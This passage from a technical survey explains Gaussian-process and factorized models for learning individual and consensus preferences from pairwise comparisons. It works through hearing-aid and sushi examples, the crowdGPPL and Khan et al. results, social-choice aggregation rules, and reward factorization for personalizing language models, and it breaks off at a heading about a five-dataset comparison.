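The product kernel uses one number for the similarity of two users across all comparisons, so the prior can't express that two wearers probably agree about speech but not about music. Under a Gaussian kernel this number is never negative, so one wearer's answers can't count as evidence that another has the opposite taste. Two users with identical recorded features have a similarity of 1, so the model gives them the same utility function and treats any disagreement between them as noise. Adding a term to the user kernel that applies only when both inputs are the same user would fix this last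 problem.

The model works badly when the features are unrelated to taste, which seems to be common. Houlsby and colleagues concluded that in their real datasets, users with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences. In such cases, long length-scales make all users nearly identical. Short ones make users unrelated, so a new user starts from a prior with mean zero. The hierarchical prior avoids both extremes because its users share a mean but still differ from each other.

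Similarities can also come from a known network of users. Wu and Amini (2026), in *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit*, started from a penalty that grows when linked users have different functions, plus $\rho$ times the squared size of each function. They proved that this penalty corresponds exactly to a product kernel. Its user part is $(L+\rho I)^{-1}$, where $L$ has each user's total link weight on its diagonal and minus the individual link weights elsewhere. Suppose three wearers form a chain, with links of weight 1 between the first and second and between the second and third. With $\rho=1$, neighbours have a correlation of 0.45, and the two wearers at the ends have a correlation of 0.2 even though they have no direct link. Wu and Amini worked with numerical rewards, but the same kernel would work with comparisons.

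### Shared preference functions

Houlsby and colleagues let the answers determine which users are alike. Their model has $D$ shared preference functions, and each user's preference function is a weighted sum of them:

$$g_u(x,y)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_{ud}\,h_d(x,y).$$

Each $h_d$ is a function of two items, where a positive value means the first is preferred, and has a Gaussian process prior with the preference kernel. Each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Weights can be negative, which reverses the preference given by the function for that user.

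Suppose $h_1$ favours clear speech and $h_2$ favours comfort. For the question "A or B?", their values are 1.5 and −1, because A is clearer but less comfortable. For "C or D?", they are 0.5 and 0.8. One wearer has weights 1 and 0.2, and another has weights 0.2 and 1. Their utility gaps are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.3 & 0.66\\ -0.7 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}}_{G}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ -1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}}_{H}.$$

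The first wearer picks A over B with probability $\Phi(1.3)=0.90$, and the second with probability $\Phi(-0.7)=0.24$. They give opposite answers because they weigh speech and comfort differently. Both are likely to pick C over D, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.82.

The same equation, $G=WH$, holds for any number of users and questions. $G$ has a row for each user and a column for each pair of items, $W$ has a row of $D$ weights for each user, and $H$ has a row for each shared function.

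Given the weights, the covariance between two users' gaps is the dot product of their weight vectors times the preference kernel. This is again a product kernel, but the user similarities are learned from the answers. Suppose two wearers' preferences depend on two shared functions, and both wearers answer the same noise-free questions about unrelated settings. Their chance of agreeing is ½ on the first question, ⅔ after one agreement, and 10/11 after nine agreements in a row. These fractions follow because the angle between two random weight vectors in a plane is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 180 degrees. Under a feature-based kernel with a similarity of 0.6, the chance stays at 0.705 however often they have agreed.

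Users can differ in more ways when there are more shared functions, so each agreement provides less information. With three functions, the chance after one agreement is 0.59.

The model can also use features, by making each weight a function of the user's features with its own Gaussian process prior. Users with similar features then tend to have similar weights. Before any answers are observed, the covariance between users' gaps is the same as under the product kernel, apart from a constant factor. The answers can then show that two users are more or less alike than their features suggest.

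A new user without features is also easy to add if the shared functions are well known, because only $D$ weights remain to estimate. If a new wearer picks B over A in the example, the wearer probably cares more about comfort than speech, or dislikes whatever $h_1$ rewards. The probability of picking F in "E or F?", where the two functions have values of 1.2 and −0.5, then rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The prediction for "C or D?" hardly changes, because the two functions have the same sign there and the first answer gave no information about their combined weight.

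This model has less trouble with new items than the hierarchical model, which uses weighted sums of kernel functions. Its shared functions are full Gaussian processes, so their uncertainty grows for items unlike any that users have compared.

### Fitting a product of two unknowns

Multiplying unknown weights by unknown functions makes the model harder to fit. Suppose the answers show that the product of one weight $w$ and one function value $h$ is close to 1. Then $w$ and $h$ are either both positive or both negative, but the answers don't determine which. The posteriors for $w$ and $h$ therefore each have two peaks, one on each side of zero.

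Expectation propagation matches means and variances, so it replaces the two peaks with one wide Gaussian centred on zero. If it does this for both $w$ and $h$, the estimated product is zero, although the answers showed it was close to 1. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2009) had met this problem in *Matchbox*, a recommender system that multiplies user traits by item traits. They used a variational step for the multiplication and expectation propagation for the rest of the model.

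Both methods choose the Gaussian that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, but they take the distributions in opposite orders. In expectation propagation, the divergence is large if the Gaussian misses a region where the true distribution has substantial probability, so the best Gaussian covers both peaks. In the variational step, the divergence is large if the Gaussian covers a region where the true distribution has almost no probability, such as the gap between the peaks, so the best Gaussian covers only one peak. Both peaks give the same predictions because $1\times1$ equals $(-1)\times(-1)$, so it doesn't matter which one the Gaussian covers.

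Houlsby and colleagues adopted this mixture. They used expectation propagation for the probit likelihood and the priors on the weights and functions, and used the variational step only for the factor that sets $G$ equal to $WH$. The algorithm cycles through all four factors until the approximation stops changing.

The resulting error bars may be unreliable. Stern and colleagues point out that in the variational update, great uncertainty about one of the two multiplied quantities produces a large reduction in uncertainty about the other, which is undesirable. The approximation of Houlsby and colleagues also treats all the weights and function values as independent, although in the true posterior an error in a weight can offset an error in a function.

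### Surplus functions and ambiguous weights

The modeller has to choose the number of shared functions, but choosing too many seems to do little harm. Houlsby and colleagues used 20 functions throughout their main comparison, and the model still predicted well on a dataset they had generated from only five. They attribute this to a pruning effect that often appears in variational methods. The variational step balances the fit to the answers against the distance between the approximate posterior and the prior. Moving a function and its weights away from zero increases that distance, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the fit. A surplus function therefore stays near zero and contributes little to the predictions.

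The weights themselves are ambiguous even when the predictions are good. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$WH=(WR^{-1})(RH),$$

so one can change the functions and adjust every user's weights to compensate. The standard Gaussian priors rule out some of these changes, such as making every function ten times larger, but they allow rotations. In the earlier example, we could replace the speech and comfort functions with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The first wearer's weights would change from 1 and 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.57, and every prediction would stay the same.

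Running the program again could give a different rotation, so it is unsafe to call one fitted function "speech" or to conclude from one large weight that a wearer cares about comfort. Predictions and angles between users' weight vectors are a better basis for interpreting the model because they don't depend on the rotation.

### A separate function for each user plus shared factors

If there are only a few shared functions, no user's taste can depart from their weighted sums. Khan, Ko and Seeger (2014), in *Scalable Collaborative Bayesian Preference Learning*, relaxed this by giving each user a private Gaussian process as well. User $u$'s utility for item $i$ is

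$$f_u(x_i)=\mu_i+\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf w_u+s_u(x_i).$$

The constant $\mu_i$ is the item's average appeal. The second term is a matrix factorisation, in which each item has $D$ hidden scores $\mathbf v_i$ and each user has $D$ weights. The last term is the user's private function of the item's features, and its kernel has variance $\sigma_s^2$.

If $V$ contains the hidden scores of all the items, averaging over the weights and private functions gives every user's utilities the same Gaussian prior, with covariance

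$$\sigma_s^2K_I+VV^{\top}.$$

This is a hierarchical prior whose covariance matrix has fewer parameters. For 100 items, an unrestricted covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, whereas ten hidden scores per item give 1,000. The factorisation can also capture links between items that don't appear in their features. Suppose two very different settings have a kernel covariance of only 0.04, but their hidden scores are 1 and 0.8. With $\sigma_s^2=0.5$, their utilities have a correlation of 0.63. If nobody has compared an item, its hidden scores are unknown, but the private functions let the model make predictions from the item's features.

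The fitting method avoids the two-peak problem by estimating $V$, $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\sigma_s^2$ as fixed parameters and averaging over all user-specific variables. Reversing the sign of $V$ leaves $VV^{\top}$ unchanged, so the sign ambiguity does not affect expectation propagation. As in the earlier hierarchical model, the algorithm alternates between fitting each user under the current prior and updating the prior. The update uses the leading eigenvectors of an item-by-item matrix, as in principal component analysis.

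Matrix factorisation is much harder with comparisons than with ratings. A program can update each item's hidden scores separately when each rating involves one item, but a comparison links two items, so a standard algorithm has to solve for all the scores together. For 9,500 films with 30 scores each, it has to solve a single system of equations with 285,000 unknowns. The method of Khan and colleagues needs only matrices with 9,500 rows.

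They tested it on the preferences of 200 people among ten types of sushi, with three training answers and one test answer per person. The loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$ on the test answers, which is 1 for guessing:

| Model | Fitting method | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process for each user | Laplace | 0.910 |
| Product kernel over users and items | Laplace | 0.897 |
| Separate process for each user | Expectation propagation | 0.875 |
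| Matrix factorisation only | Variational bound | 0.856 |
| Combined model | Variational bound | 0.854 |
| Combined model | Expectation propagation | 0.798 |

Adding user features through the product kernel reduced the loss by 0.013, less than the 0.035 reduction from fitting separate models with expectation propagation instead of Laplace. Adding the factorisation reduced it by a further 0.077. Adding the private functions to the factorisation barely reduced the loss when both models used the variational bound. The test was small, and the researchers chose the kernel settings that gave the lowest loss on the test answers, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

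The private functions helped more with 100 types of sushi and 5,000 people, each of whom supplied ten training answers. With ten hidden scores per item, the loss was 0.730 for the factorisation and 0.690 for the combined model. With 30 scores, the combined model's loss rose to 0.710. The combined model estimates the hidden scores as fixed numbers, so it lacks the pruning that limited the harm of choosing too many functions in Houlsby and colleagues' model.

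Khan and colleagues also created comparisons from film ratings, pairing films that a person had rated 5 with films they had rated 1. They compared their model with one that learns an unrestricted covariance matrix and ignores item features:

| Users | Films | Loss, unrestricted covariance | Loss, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 | 1,500 | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| 4,600 | 3,500 | 0.375 | 0.368 |
| 45,600 | 9,500 | 0.576 | 0.390 |

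The unrestricted model overfitted the smallest dataset. On the largest, it had not converged after 100 passes through the data, so the row for that dataset mostly reflects the speed of the two methods. Comparing only the best-rated films with the worst-rated also left out the close decisions that are hardest to predict.

### Computing cost

Write $U$ for the number of users, $m_u$ for the number of answers from user $u$, $P$ for the number of distinct pairs that anyone has compared and $N$ for the number of items. Houlsby and colleagues timed most of the models on 100 users with 20 answers each about sushi, using their own implementations:

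| Model | Dominant cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each user | $\sum_u m_u^3$ | 0.8 |
| Hierarchical prior | $UP^3$ | 20.0 |
| Product kernel over users and items | $\big(\sum_u m_u\big)^3$ | 215.1 |
| Shared functions, no user features | $DP^3$ | 4.3 |
| Shared functions with user features | $D(U^3+P^3)$ | 5.7 |
| Shared factors and private functions | $\sum_u m_u^3+N^2D$ | not timed |

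The time for the product kernel excludes hyperparameter tuning. It also grows fastest with the number of users, because all the answers go into one large matrix. By the formula, increasing the number of users from 100 to 1,000 would multiply the time by 1,000, to about 60 hours. The time for the hierarchical prior would grow tenfold, and the time for shared functions without user features would grow even less, provided the new users compared the same pairs as the old ones.

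Shared functions become slow to compute when there are many pairs, and the number of pairs can far exceed the number of items. Khan and colleagues argue that neither this model nor the product kernel can handle more than a few hundred items. Houlsby and colleagues had already reduced the problem with inducing points. They used 25 pairs to stand in for all the others, which makes the time grow in proportion to the number of pairs instead of its cube. The timings for shared functions in the table include this shortcut.

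Users who have given many answers are the bottleneck in Khan and colleagues' model. The researchers limited the number of answers per user by drawing a new random sample of these users' answers in each round. On a four-core computer, one round took about a minute and a half with a million answers about films and almost an hour with three million. Computing each user's part on a different processor would reduce the time, because the users are independent once the prior is fixed.

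A clinic with 100 wearers could use any of these models. If it has good reason to expect audiograms to predict preferences, the product kernel is the simplest way to use them for a wearer who hasn't made any comparisons. If the clinic has thousands of wearers, or doubts that their features predict preferences, shared functions or factors are safer.

### Shared functions in language-model training

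Shared functions have become a common way to adapt language models to individual users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) both model each person's reward for a response as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. They use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, with a Bradley-Terry likelihood.

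Shenfeld and colleagues again found training sensitive to its starting point, and either the weights or the functions tended to become very large, because $WH$ does not determine its two factors. They start training from a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in the table of answers, and penalise large weights. For a new user they keep the functions fixed, so estimating the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution, and 10 to 20 answers are enough.

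*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The weights can then be read as proportions, but the model can't represent a user who dislikes what a function rewards. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users who often had opposite preferences. With one shared function, a model with non-negative weights was right 51% of the time, and one with signed weights was right 89% of the time. The non-negative model needed a second function to match that accuracy.

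Most of these methods estimate one value for each weight and ignore the uncertainty, which is greatest for new users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a Gaussian distribution that narrows as the user gives more answers, and derives the weights from it. On a benchmark with very diverse simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 94.4% of comparisons correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones. For new users, a single reward model for everyone reached 90.5%, and Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.1%. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's judgments of chatbot responses, the advantage of Lee and colleagues' method over the single model for new users was much smaller, 61.6% against 60.2%.

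Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights on PRISM or on a second real dataset, Community Alignment. They split each user's weights into a part common to all users and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The method could detect strong individual differences, since it recovered artificial ones that the researchers added to PRISM, but it might have missed weaker ones.

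They also found why Bose and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy. The released code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left preferred responses as plain text, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than a reward model without personal weights.

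## Separating the consensus of a large crowd from individual taste

Researchers often collect comparisons online from thousands of people who answer only a few questions each. In one dataset, 1,442 people read pairs of short arguments, drawn from 1,052 arguments in online debates, and chose the more convincing one. Each person gave about a dozen answers. The aim is usually to learn the consensus, meaning what the crowd as a whole prefers. Most earlier methods treat disagreement between annotators as error, which can bias the estimated consensus when the few people who judged an item are unrepresentative.

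### How a few judges can bias the consensus

Suppose argument A tells a personal story and argument B cites statistics. Half the crowd likes stories and prefers A by a utility gap of 1. The other half likes statistics and prefers B by a gap of 2. On average, the crowd prefers B by 0.5.

Ten people compare A with B, and nine of them happen to like stories. With $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$, these ten choose A about 76% of the time. A model with one utility function for everyone fits a utility gap of $\Phi^{-1}(0.76)=0.70$, so it ranks A above B. More answers from the same mix of people would increase the model's confidence in this wrong order.

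CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, estimates how accurate each annotator is. In this example it would make the bias worse, because the one person who likes statistics disagrees with the other nine. The model would estimate a low accuracy for that person and give their answer less weight.

A model can use the annotators' other answers to allow for personal taste. If the nine have also favoured stories in other comparisons, their votes for A partly reflect that taste.

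### A consensus function plus personal components

Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, developed a model called crowdGPPL that does this. The utility of an item with features $x$ for user $u$ is

$$f_u(x)=t(x)+\sum_{c=1}^{C}w_c(u)\,v_c(x).$$

The consensus function $t$ is the same for everyone. Each item component $v_c$ describes one way tastes differ, and the weight $w_c(u)$ gives the strength and direction of its effect on user $u$. All these functions have zero-mean Gaussian process priors. The kernel for $t$ and $v_c$ uses item features, and the kernel for $w_c$ uses user features. If there are no user features, the users' weights are independent.

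In the example, a single component is enough. Story lovers have a weight of 1 and statistics lovers a weight of −1. The gap between A and B is −0.5 in the consensus function and 1.5 in the component, so the total gap is $-0.5+1.5=1$ for story lovers and $-0.5-1.5=-2$ for statistics lovers. If the model has learned both groups' gaps, the consensus gap is halfway between them, regardless of how many people from each group judged this pair.

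If only story lovers have judged the pair, their answers determine only the sum of the two gaps, which is 1. If both gaps have a prior variance of 1, the model attributes half of the sum to the consensus, giving an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The estimate still has the wrong sign, but its standard deviation is larger than the estimate itself, so the sign is suitably uncertain. Other people's answers about similar stories can improve the estimate because they provide information about the component.

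The shared preference functions of Houlsby and colleagues work similarly, but their fitting method stores values for pairs of items. CrowdGPPL stores values for individual items, so it gives each item a utility and can rank items directly. Khan and colleagues' model represents each item's average appeal as a separate constant, so it can't estimate the average appeal of an argument that nobody has judged. CrowdGPPL estimates it from the argument's features, using the function $t$.

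As in Houlsby and colleagues' model, setting the number of components, $C$, too high does little harm. Here each component has its own scale parameter, with a gamma prior, that sets its prior variance. The fitting method repeatedly re-estimates this variance from the size of the component's current values. An unneeded component would predict differences between users that don't appear in their answers, so fitting the answers shrinks its values towards zero. This lowers its estimated variance, which shrinks the values further. When Simpson and Gurevych fitted 50 components to the argument data, many ended up with small variances and had little effect on the predictions.

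### Inducing points

Inducing points reduce the cubic running time of a direct computation. The modeller picks $M$ representative inputs as the inducing points and estimates the utility function only there. The kernel then gives the utility of every other item as a weighted sum of the utilities at these points, plus some leftover uncertainty.

Take the three hearing-aid settings that boost high frequencies by 10, 12 and 20 decibels, and use A and C as the inducing points. With a length-scale of 4 decibels, the kernel gives

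$$f(B)\approx 0.88\,f(A)+0.10\,f(C),$$

with a leftover variance of 0.21. An answer about B now changes the model only through A and C. However many answers people give about B, the leftover variance will stay at 0.21. This loses little when the inducing points are close together compared with the length-scale.

*Pseudo Inputs for Pairwise Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2012) had already adapted this idea to the probit model for comparisons. Simpson and Gurevych group the items into $M$ clusters and use the cluster centres as inducing points. Optimising the positions of the points instead takes much more computation or gives up the guarantee that the algorithm converges.

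### Learning from small batches of answers

Inducing points alone are not enough for a very large dataset if each update has to process every answer. Stochastic variational inference, a version of the variational inference used for softmax models, uses only a small random sample of the answers at each update.

The probit likelihood first has to become Gaussian. The method records a win for the first item as 1 and a loss as 0, and treats this number as the predicted probability plus Gaussian noise. It then replaces the curve $\Phi$ with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. Suppose the model currently estimates a gap of 0.5, so the first item should win with probability 0.69. The slope of $\Phi$ there is 0.35. If the first item does win, the result is 0.31 higher than predicted, which corresponds to a measured gap of

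$$0.5+\frac{0.31}{0.35}\approx1.4.$$

The noise variance of this measurement is about 1.7, so one answer has only a modest effect. (The slope formula printed in the paper is $\Phi(1-\Phi)$, which belongs to the logistic curve. It gives 0.21 here instead of 0.35, so anyone reprogramming the method should check this step.)

For a single utility function, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Choose the inducing points and start with their prior mean and covariance.
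2. Draw a random batch of $B$ answers from the full set of $P$.
3. Linearise the probit term for each answer in the batch.
4. Update the mean and covariance of the inducing values, and return to step 3 until the slopes stop changing.
5. Update the scale parameter.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new batches until the fit stops improving.

The update in step 4 is a weighted average of old and new information. If $S$ is the covariance of the inducing values, then

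$$S_{\text{new}}^{-1}=(1-\rho)\,S_{\text{old}}^{-1}+\rho\left(s\,K^{-1}+\frac{P}{B}\,H^{\top}Q^{-1}H\right).$$

Here $K/s$ is the prior covariance of the inducing values, $H$ describes how each inducing value affects the predictions for the batch, and $Q$ contains the noise variances. The factor $P/B$ scales up the batch as though the whole dataset resembled it. With 16,398 answers and batches of 200, each answer in a batch counts 82 times. Since any one batch may be unusual, the step size $\rho$ is small and shrinks. With the settings for the argument data, it falls from 0.12 at the first step to 0.015 at the hundredth.

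For crowdGPPL, the algorithm updates the consensus, the item components and the user weights in turn, holding the others at their current estimates. With $M$ inducing items, the calculations for the items take time per step proportional to

$$C\,(M^3+M^2B+MB^2)$$

and memory proportional to $CM^2+MB+B^2$. The calculations for the users have costs of the same form, with inducing users in place of inducing items. None of these costs depends on the total number of items, users or answers.

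The earlier sparse method of Houlsby and colleagues processes all the data in every update, and its memory is proportional to $(P+U)M$ for $U$ users. With 500 inducing points, it would store about 500 million numbers for a million answers. By the formula above, crowdGPPL with 50 components and batches of 200 stores about 13 million numbers for the items, for either ten thousand or a million answers.

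A larger dataset may need more steps, even though each step takes the same amount of computation. Inducing users also help only if the user features show which users are alike. Without features, one user's weights provide no information about another's, so the program has to store weights for every user. The argument data have no user features, but storing 50 weights and their variances per person is enough.

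### Simulations and sushi

Simpson and Gurevych first tested the model on simulated crowds whose preferences followed its assumptions. It recovered the consensus ranking better than a single pooled utility function, which was less accurate because some users consistently deviated from the consensus. It also did better than fitting each user separately and averaging the results. With more than 500 answers, it recovered the underlying components reasonably well, even when the model had the wrong number of components.

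The sushi data are a more realistic test. The first two columns of the table are for ten types of sushi and the last is for 100 types. Each cell gives the accuracy on held-back answers, followed by the average of $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 for guessing:

| Model | 100 users, 5 answers each | 100 users, 20 answers each | 5,000 users, 10 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function for everyone | 65%, 0.62 | 65%, 0.62 | 65%, 0.62 |
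| Separate model for each user | 67%, 0.64 | 83%, 0.40 | 75%, 0.60 |
| Shared functions (Houlsby and colleagues), no user features | 69%, 0.59 | 84%, 0.33 | 76%, 0.50 |
| CrowdGPPL | 71%, 0.56 | 84%, 0.33 | 76%, 0.50 |
| CrowdGPPL, no user features | 70%, 0.58 | 85%, 0.31 | 78%, 0.50 |
| CrowdGPPL, no user features or consensus | 68%, 0.60 | 84%, 0.33 | 76%, 0.51 |

Compared with separate models, crowdGPPL improved accuracy by four percentage points when users had given five answers and by one point when they had given 20. On the largest dataset, accuracy also improved by one point, but the predicted probabilities were much better. The separate models ranked that dataset's 100 types of sushi slightly better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.60 compared with 0.54 for crowdGPPL (τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones).

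The consensus function added one or two percentage points of accuracy. User features such as age group and region helped only on the smallest dataset, if at all. Accuracy on the two smaller datasets was about the same with or without inducing points. Inducing points didn't make crowdGPPL faster than its rivals at this scale. On the largest dataset, crowdGPPL, the separate models and the model of Houlsby and colleagues all took about half an hour.

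### Convincing arguments

The arguments covered 16 topics with two opposing sides each. Simpson and Gurevych left out one side of one topic at a time, trained on the other 31, and predicted comparisons between the arguments on the omitted side. Each round had about 16,400 training answers and 529 test pairs. Because none of the test arguments appeared in training, the models had to rely on 32,310 features of the text.

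The distance between arguments grows with the number of features, so having this many can make any two arguments look unrelated. To compensate, the researchers set each feature's length-scale to about 3,600 times the median distance between arguments on that feature. They chose the multiplier based on training accuracy.

They compared crowdGPPL with a pooled Gaussian process and with a two-stage method, which estimated utilities with CrowdBT and then fitted a Gaussian process to them:

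| | Pooled | CrowdBT, then Gaussian process | CrowdGPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: accuracy | 77% | 75% | 79% |
| Consensus: Kendall's τ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Consensus: average $-\ln p$ | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Personal: accuracy | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| Personal: Kendall's τ | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Personal: average $-\ln p$ | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Modelling individual taste with crowdGPPL improved the accuracy of the consensus by two percentage points over the pooled model, or about 11 more correct pairs out of 529. The improvement in the ranking was statistically significant, but the probabilities were slightly worse for both the consensus and personal preferences. CrowdGPPL is the better choice for someone who needs only a ranking, but someone who needs probabilities has no reason here to choose it over the much simpler pooled model.

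The two-stage method did worst on accuracy and ranking, as we'd expect if disagreement reflects taste. But its first stage also estimates the utilities without using the text, which could explain the poor results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CrowdBT's assumption.

The consensus function mattered more than the personal components. Without it, personal accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, below the pooled model, because most people had given too few answers to reveal their taste. For people with more than 50 training answers, accuracy was 74% with or without the consensus function, compared with 72% for the pooled model.

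Accuracy levelled off as the researchers added inducing points, while running time kept rising steeply. Smaller batches didn't reduce accuracy but needed more steps, so the researchers recommend batches of at least 200 answers. Running time rose only slightly with the number of arguments and answers.

### What the consensus represents

The consensus function $t$ gives the utilities of an imaginary user whose weights are all zero. The answers alone don't determine $t$, because adding a constant to everyone's weight on a component and subtracting that constant times the component from $t$ changes no prediction. The prior for the weights has mean zero, which removes this ambiguity and makes $t$ approximately the average taste of the people in the data.

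The model can therefore correct for an unrepresentative group judging one item, but not for an unrepresentative crowd. If 90% of all annotators like stories, their average gap is $0.9\times1-0.1\times2=0.7$ in favour of A, so the consensus will favour A even if the wider public is evenly split.

The average preference can also conflict with the majority's. Suppose 70% of people prefer B by 0.8 and 30% prefer A by 3. The average gap favours A by 0.34, so the consensus function would rank A first. A pooled model would rank B first because B would win 55% of comparisons. The minority's larger gap may reflect more consistent answers rather than stronger feelings.

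Pooling different people's comparisons acts as a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the Bradley-Terry model fits a free score for each item to unlimited pooled comparisons, the scores rank the items exactly by Borda score, which is the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This rule favours broadly acceptable items, and critics object that it can reward bland items over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

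The Borda winner can have a much lower average utility than the item with the highest average utility. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let $\beta$ be the log-odds of choosing an item with utility 1 over an item with utility 0. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that for $\beta=10$ the Borda winner has at least 1/25 of the highest average utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) raises this bound to about 1/10, and for large $\beta$ some cases come close to the new bound. These bounds describe the worst case, so the loss in a typical dataset could be much smaller.

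A single consensus score also hides how much people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) recommends estimating a distribution of utilities for each option, which can reveal that the model's inputs leave out differences between annotators. CrowdGPPL's components provide such a distribution. In the first example, the gap between A and B has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 across the crowd. But a Gaussian can't represent two distinct groups, so the model's Gaussian weights would imply that 37% of people prefer A, when half do.

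### Choosing a rule for the group

Two recent methods combine Gaussian processes or related kernel methods with comparisons from several people, and both have an explicit rule for turning different preferences into one decision. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, study designs with at least four measured objectives, such as cost and safety. Gaussian processes predict the objectives, and a small set of "archetypes" describes different ways of trading them off. The method picks the design with the highest average utility, weighting each archetype by how common it is. It assigns an archetype to each answer rather than to each person, so unlike crowdGPPL, it can't use someone's earlier answers to predict their later ones.

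*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate utility function for each person and lets a facilitator choose the rule for combining them. The method uses kernels, but replaces the Gaussian process posterior with confidence intervals that are easier to analyse. For each option, the rule sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives them weights proportional to $1, r, r^2$ and so on. With $r=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $r$ approaches 0 only the worst-off person counts.

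Suppose three people sharing an office have utilities of 2, 2 and −1 for one temperature, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for another. The first temperature has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.7. With $r=0.5$, which subtracts half the standard deviation from each average, the second wins by 0.66 to 0.29. But this rule depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero, which comparisons don't determine. Adding a constant to one person's utilities never changes which option has the highest average, but it can change who counts as worst off. A group that wants to protect its worst-off member therefore needs a common reference point, such as a temperature that everyone finds just tolerable.

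Adachi and colleagues also consider people who influence each other's votes. In their example, an influential person's public votes reflect 90% their own utility and 10% a follower's, while the follower's reflect 60% the influential person's utility and 40% their own. Averaging the two public utilities gives the influential person three times the follower's weight. The researchers prove that unless everyone agrees on the best option, no rule of this kind is immune to every pattern of influence. Their method estimates who influences whom by comparing some public votes with private ones, which cost more to collect. It can then correct the public votes, so it needs fewer private ones.

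## Testing whether sharing across users helps

Sharing answers between users can make predictions better or worse. If two hearing-aid wearers have unrelated tastes, a model that treats them as similar will make wrong predictions about one from the other's answers. A clinic choosing a model therefore needs to know how similar each model assumes users are, and to test whether that assumption improves predictions.

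### What each model assumes about two users

Most of the models for many users imply a covariance of the form

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f_u(x),\,f_v(x')\big)=c(u,v)\;k(x,x'),$$

where $k$ is the kernel for items and $c(u,v)$ is the similarity of users $u$ and $v$. They differ mainly in $c$. In the earlier example, one wearer picks setting $a$ over $b$, and the two utilities are independent with variance 1 and $\sigma^2=\tfrac12$. The table gives the chance that a second wearer, who has answered nothing, also picks $a$. It assumes that everyone has a similarity of 1 with themselves.

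| Model | Similarity of two different users | Example value | Second wearer picks $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Always 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Common mean function | The same for every pair of users | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Product kernel | Computed from user features | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Shared preference functions | Dot product of learned weights | −0.6 | 0.37 |
| One pooled model | Always 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

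The constant similarity in the second row comes from writing each user's utility function as a common function plus a personal deviation, $f_u=m+d_u$. Suppose $m$ and all the deviations are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero, and that $m$ has kernel $k_m$ and each $d_u$ has kernel $k_d$. The covariance is then the expected value of

$$\big(m(x)+d_u(x)\big)\big(m(x')+d_v(x')\big).$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. The two that combine $m$ with a deviation average to zero because $m$ and the deviations are independent. The term $d_u(x)\,d_v(x')$ also averages to zero, unless $u$ and $v$ are the same user. This leaves

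$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f_u(x),\,f_v(x')\big)=\begin{cases}k_m(x,x') & \text{for different users,}\\ k_m(x,x')+k_d(x,x') & \text{for the same user.}\end{cases}$$

If $k_m=\alpha k$ and $k_d=(1-\alpha)k$, any two different users have a similarity of $\alpha$. *Client-server multi-task learning from distributed datasets* (2008) uses such a mixing parameter, with 1 giving the pooled model and 0 giving separate models. A clinic can estimate $\alpha$ by maximising the evidence, and a value close to 0 or 1 suggests that one of these simpler models would be enough.

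Under this model, other people's answers cannot remove all the uncertainty about a new wearer. With $\alpha=0.6$, the new wearer's utility gap between $a$ and $b$ has a prior variance of 2. Even if answers from thousands of earlier wearers determined the common function exactly, the variance would still be 0.8, because those answers contain no information about the new wearer's deviation. The model also assumes that every pair of users is equally similar, which is a poor assumption when users form distinct groups. For this reason, *Infinite Shift-invariant Grouped Multi-task Learning for Gaussian Processes* (2012) replaces the single common function with several.

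Two of the earlier models don't fit neatly into one row. The hierarchical prior of Birlutiu and colleagues estimates the common function as a fixed mean and also learns the covariance of the deviations. CrowdGPPL's similarity is a dot product of weights plus a constant from its consensus function.

### A comparison on five datasets

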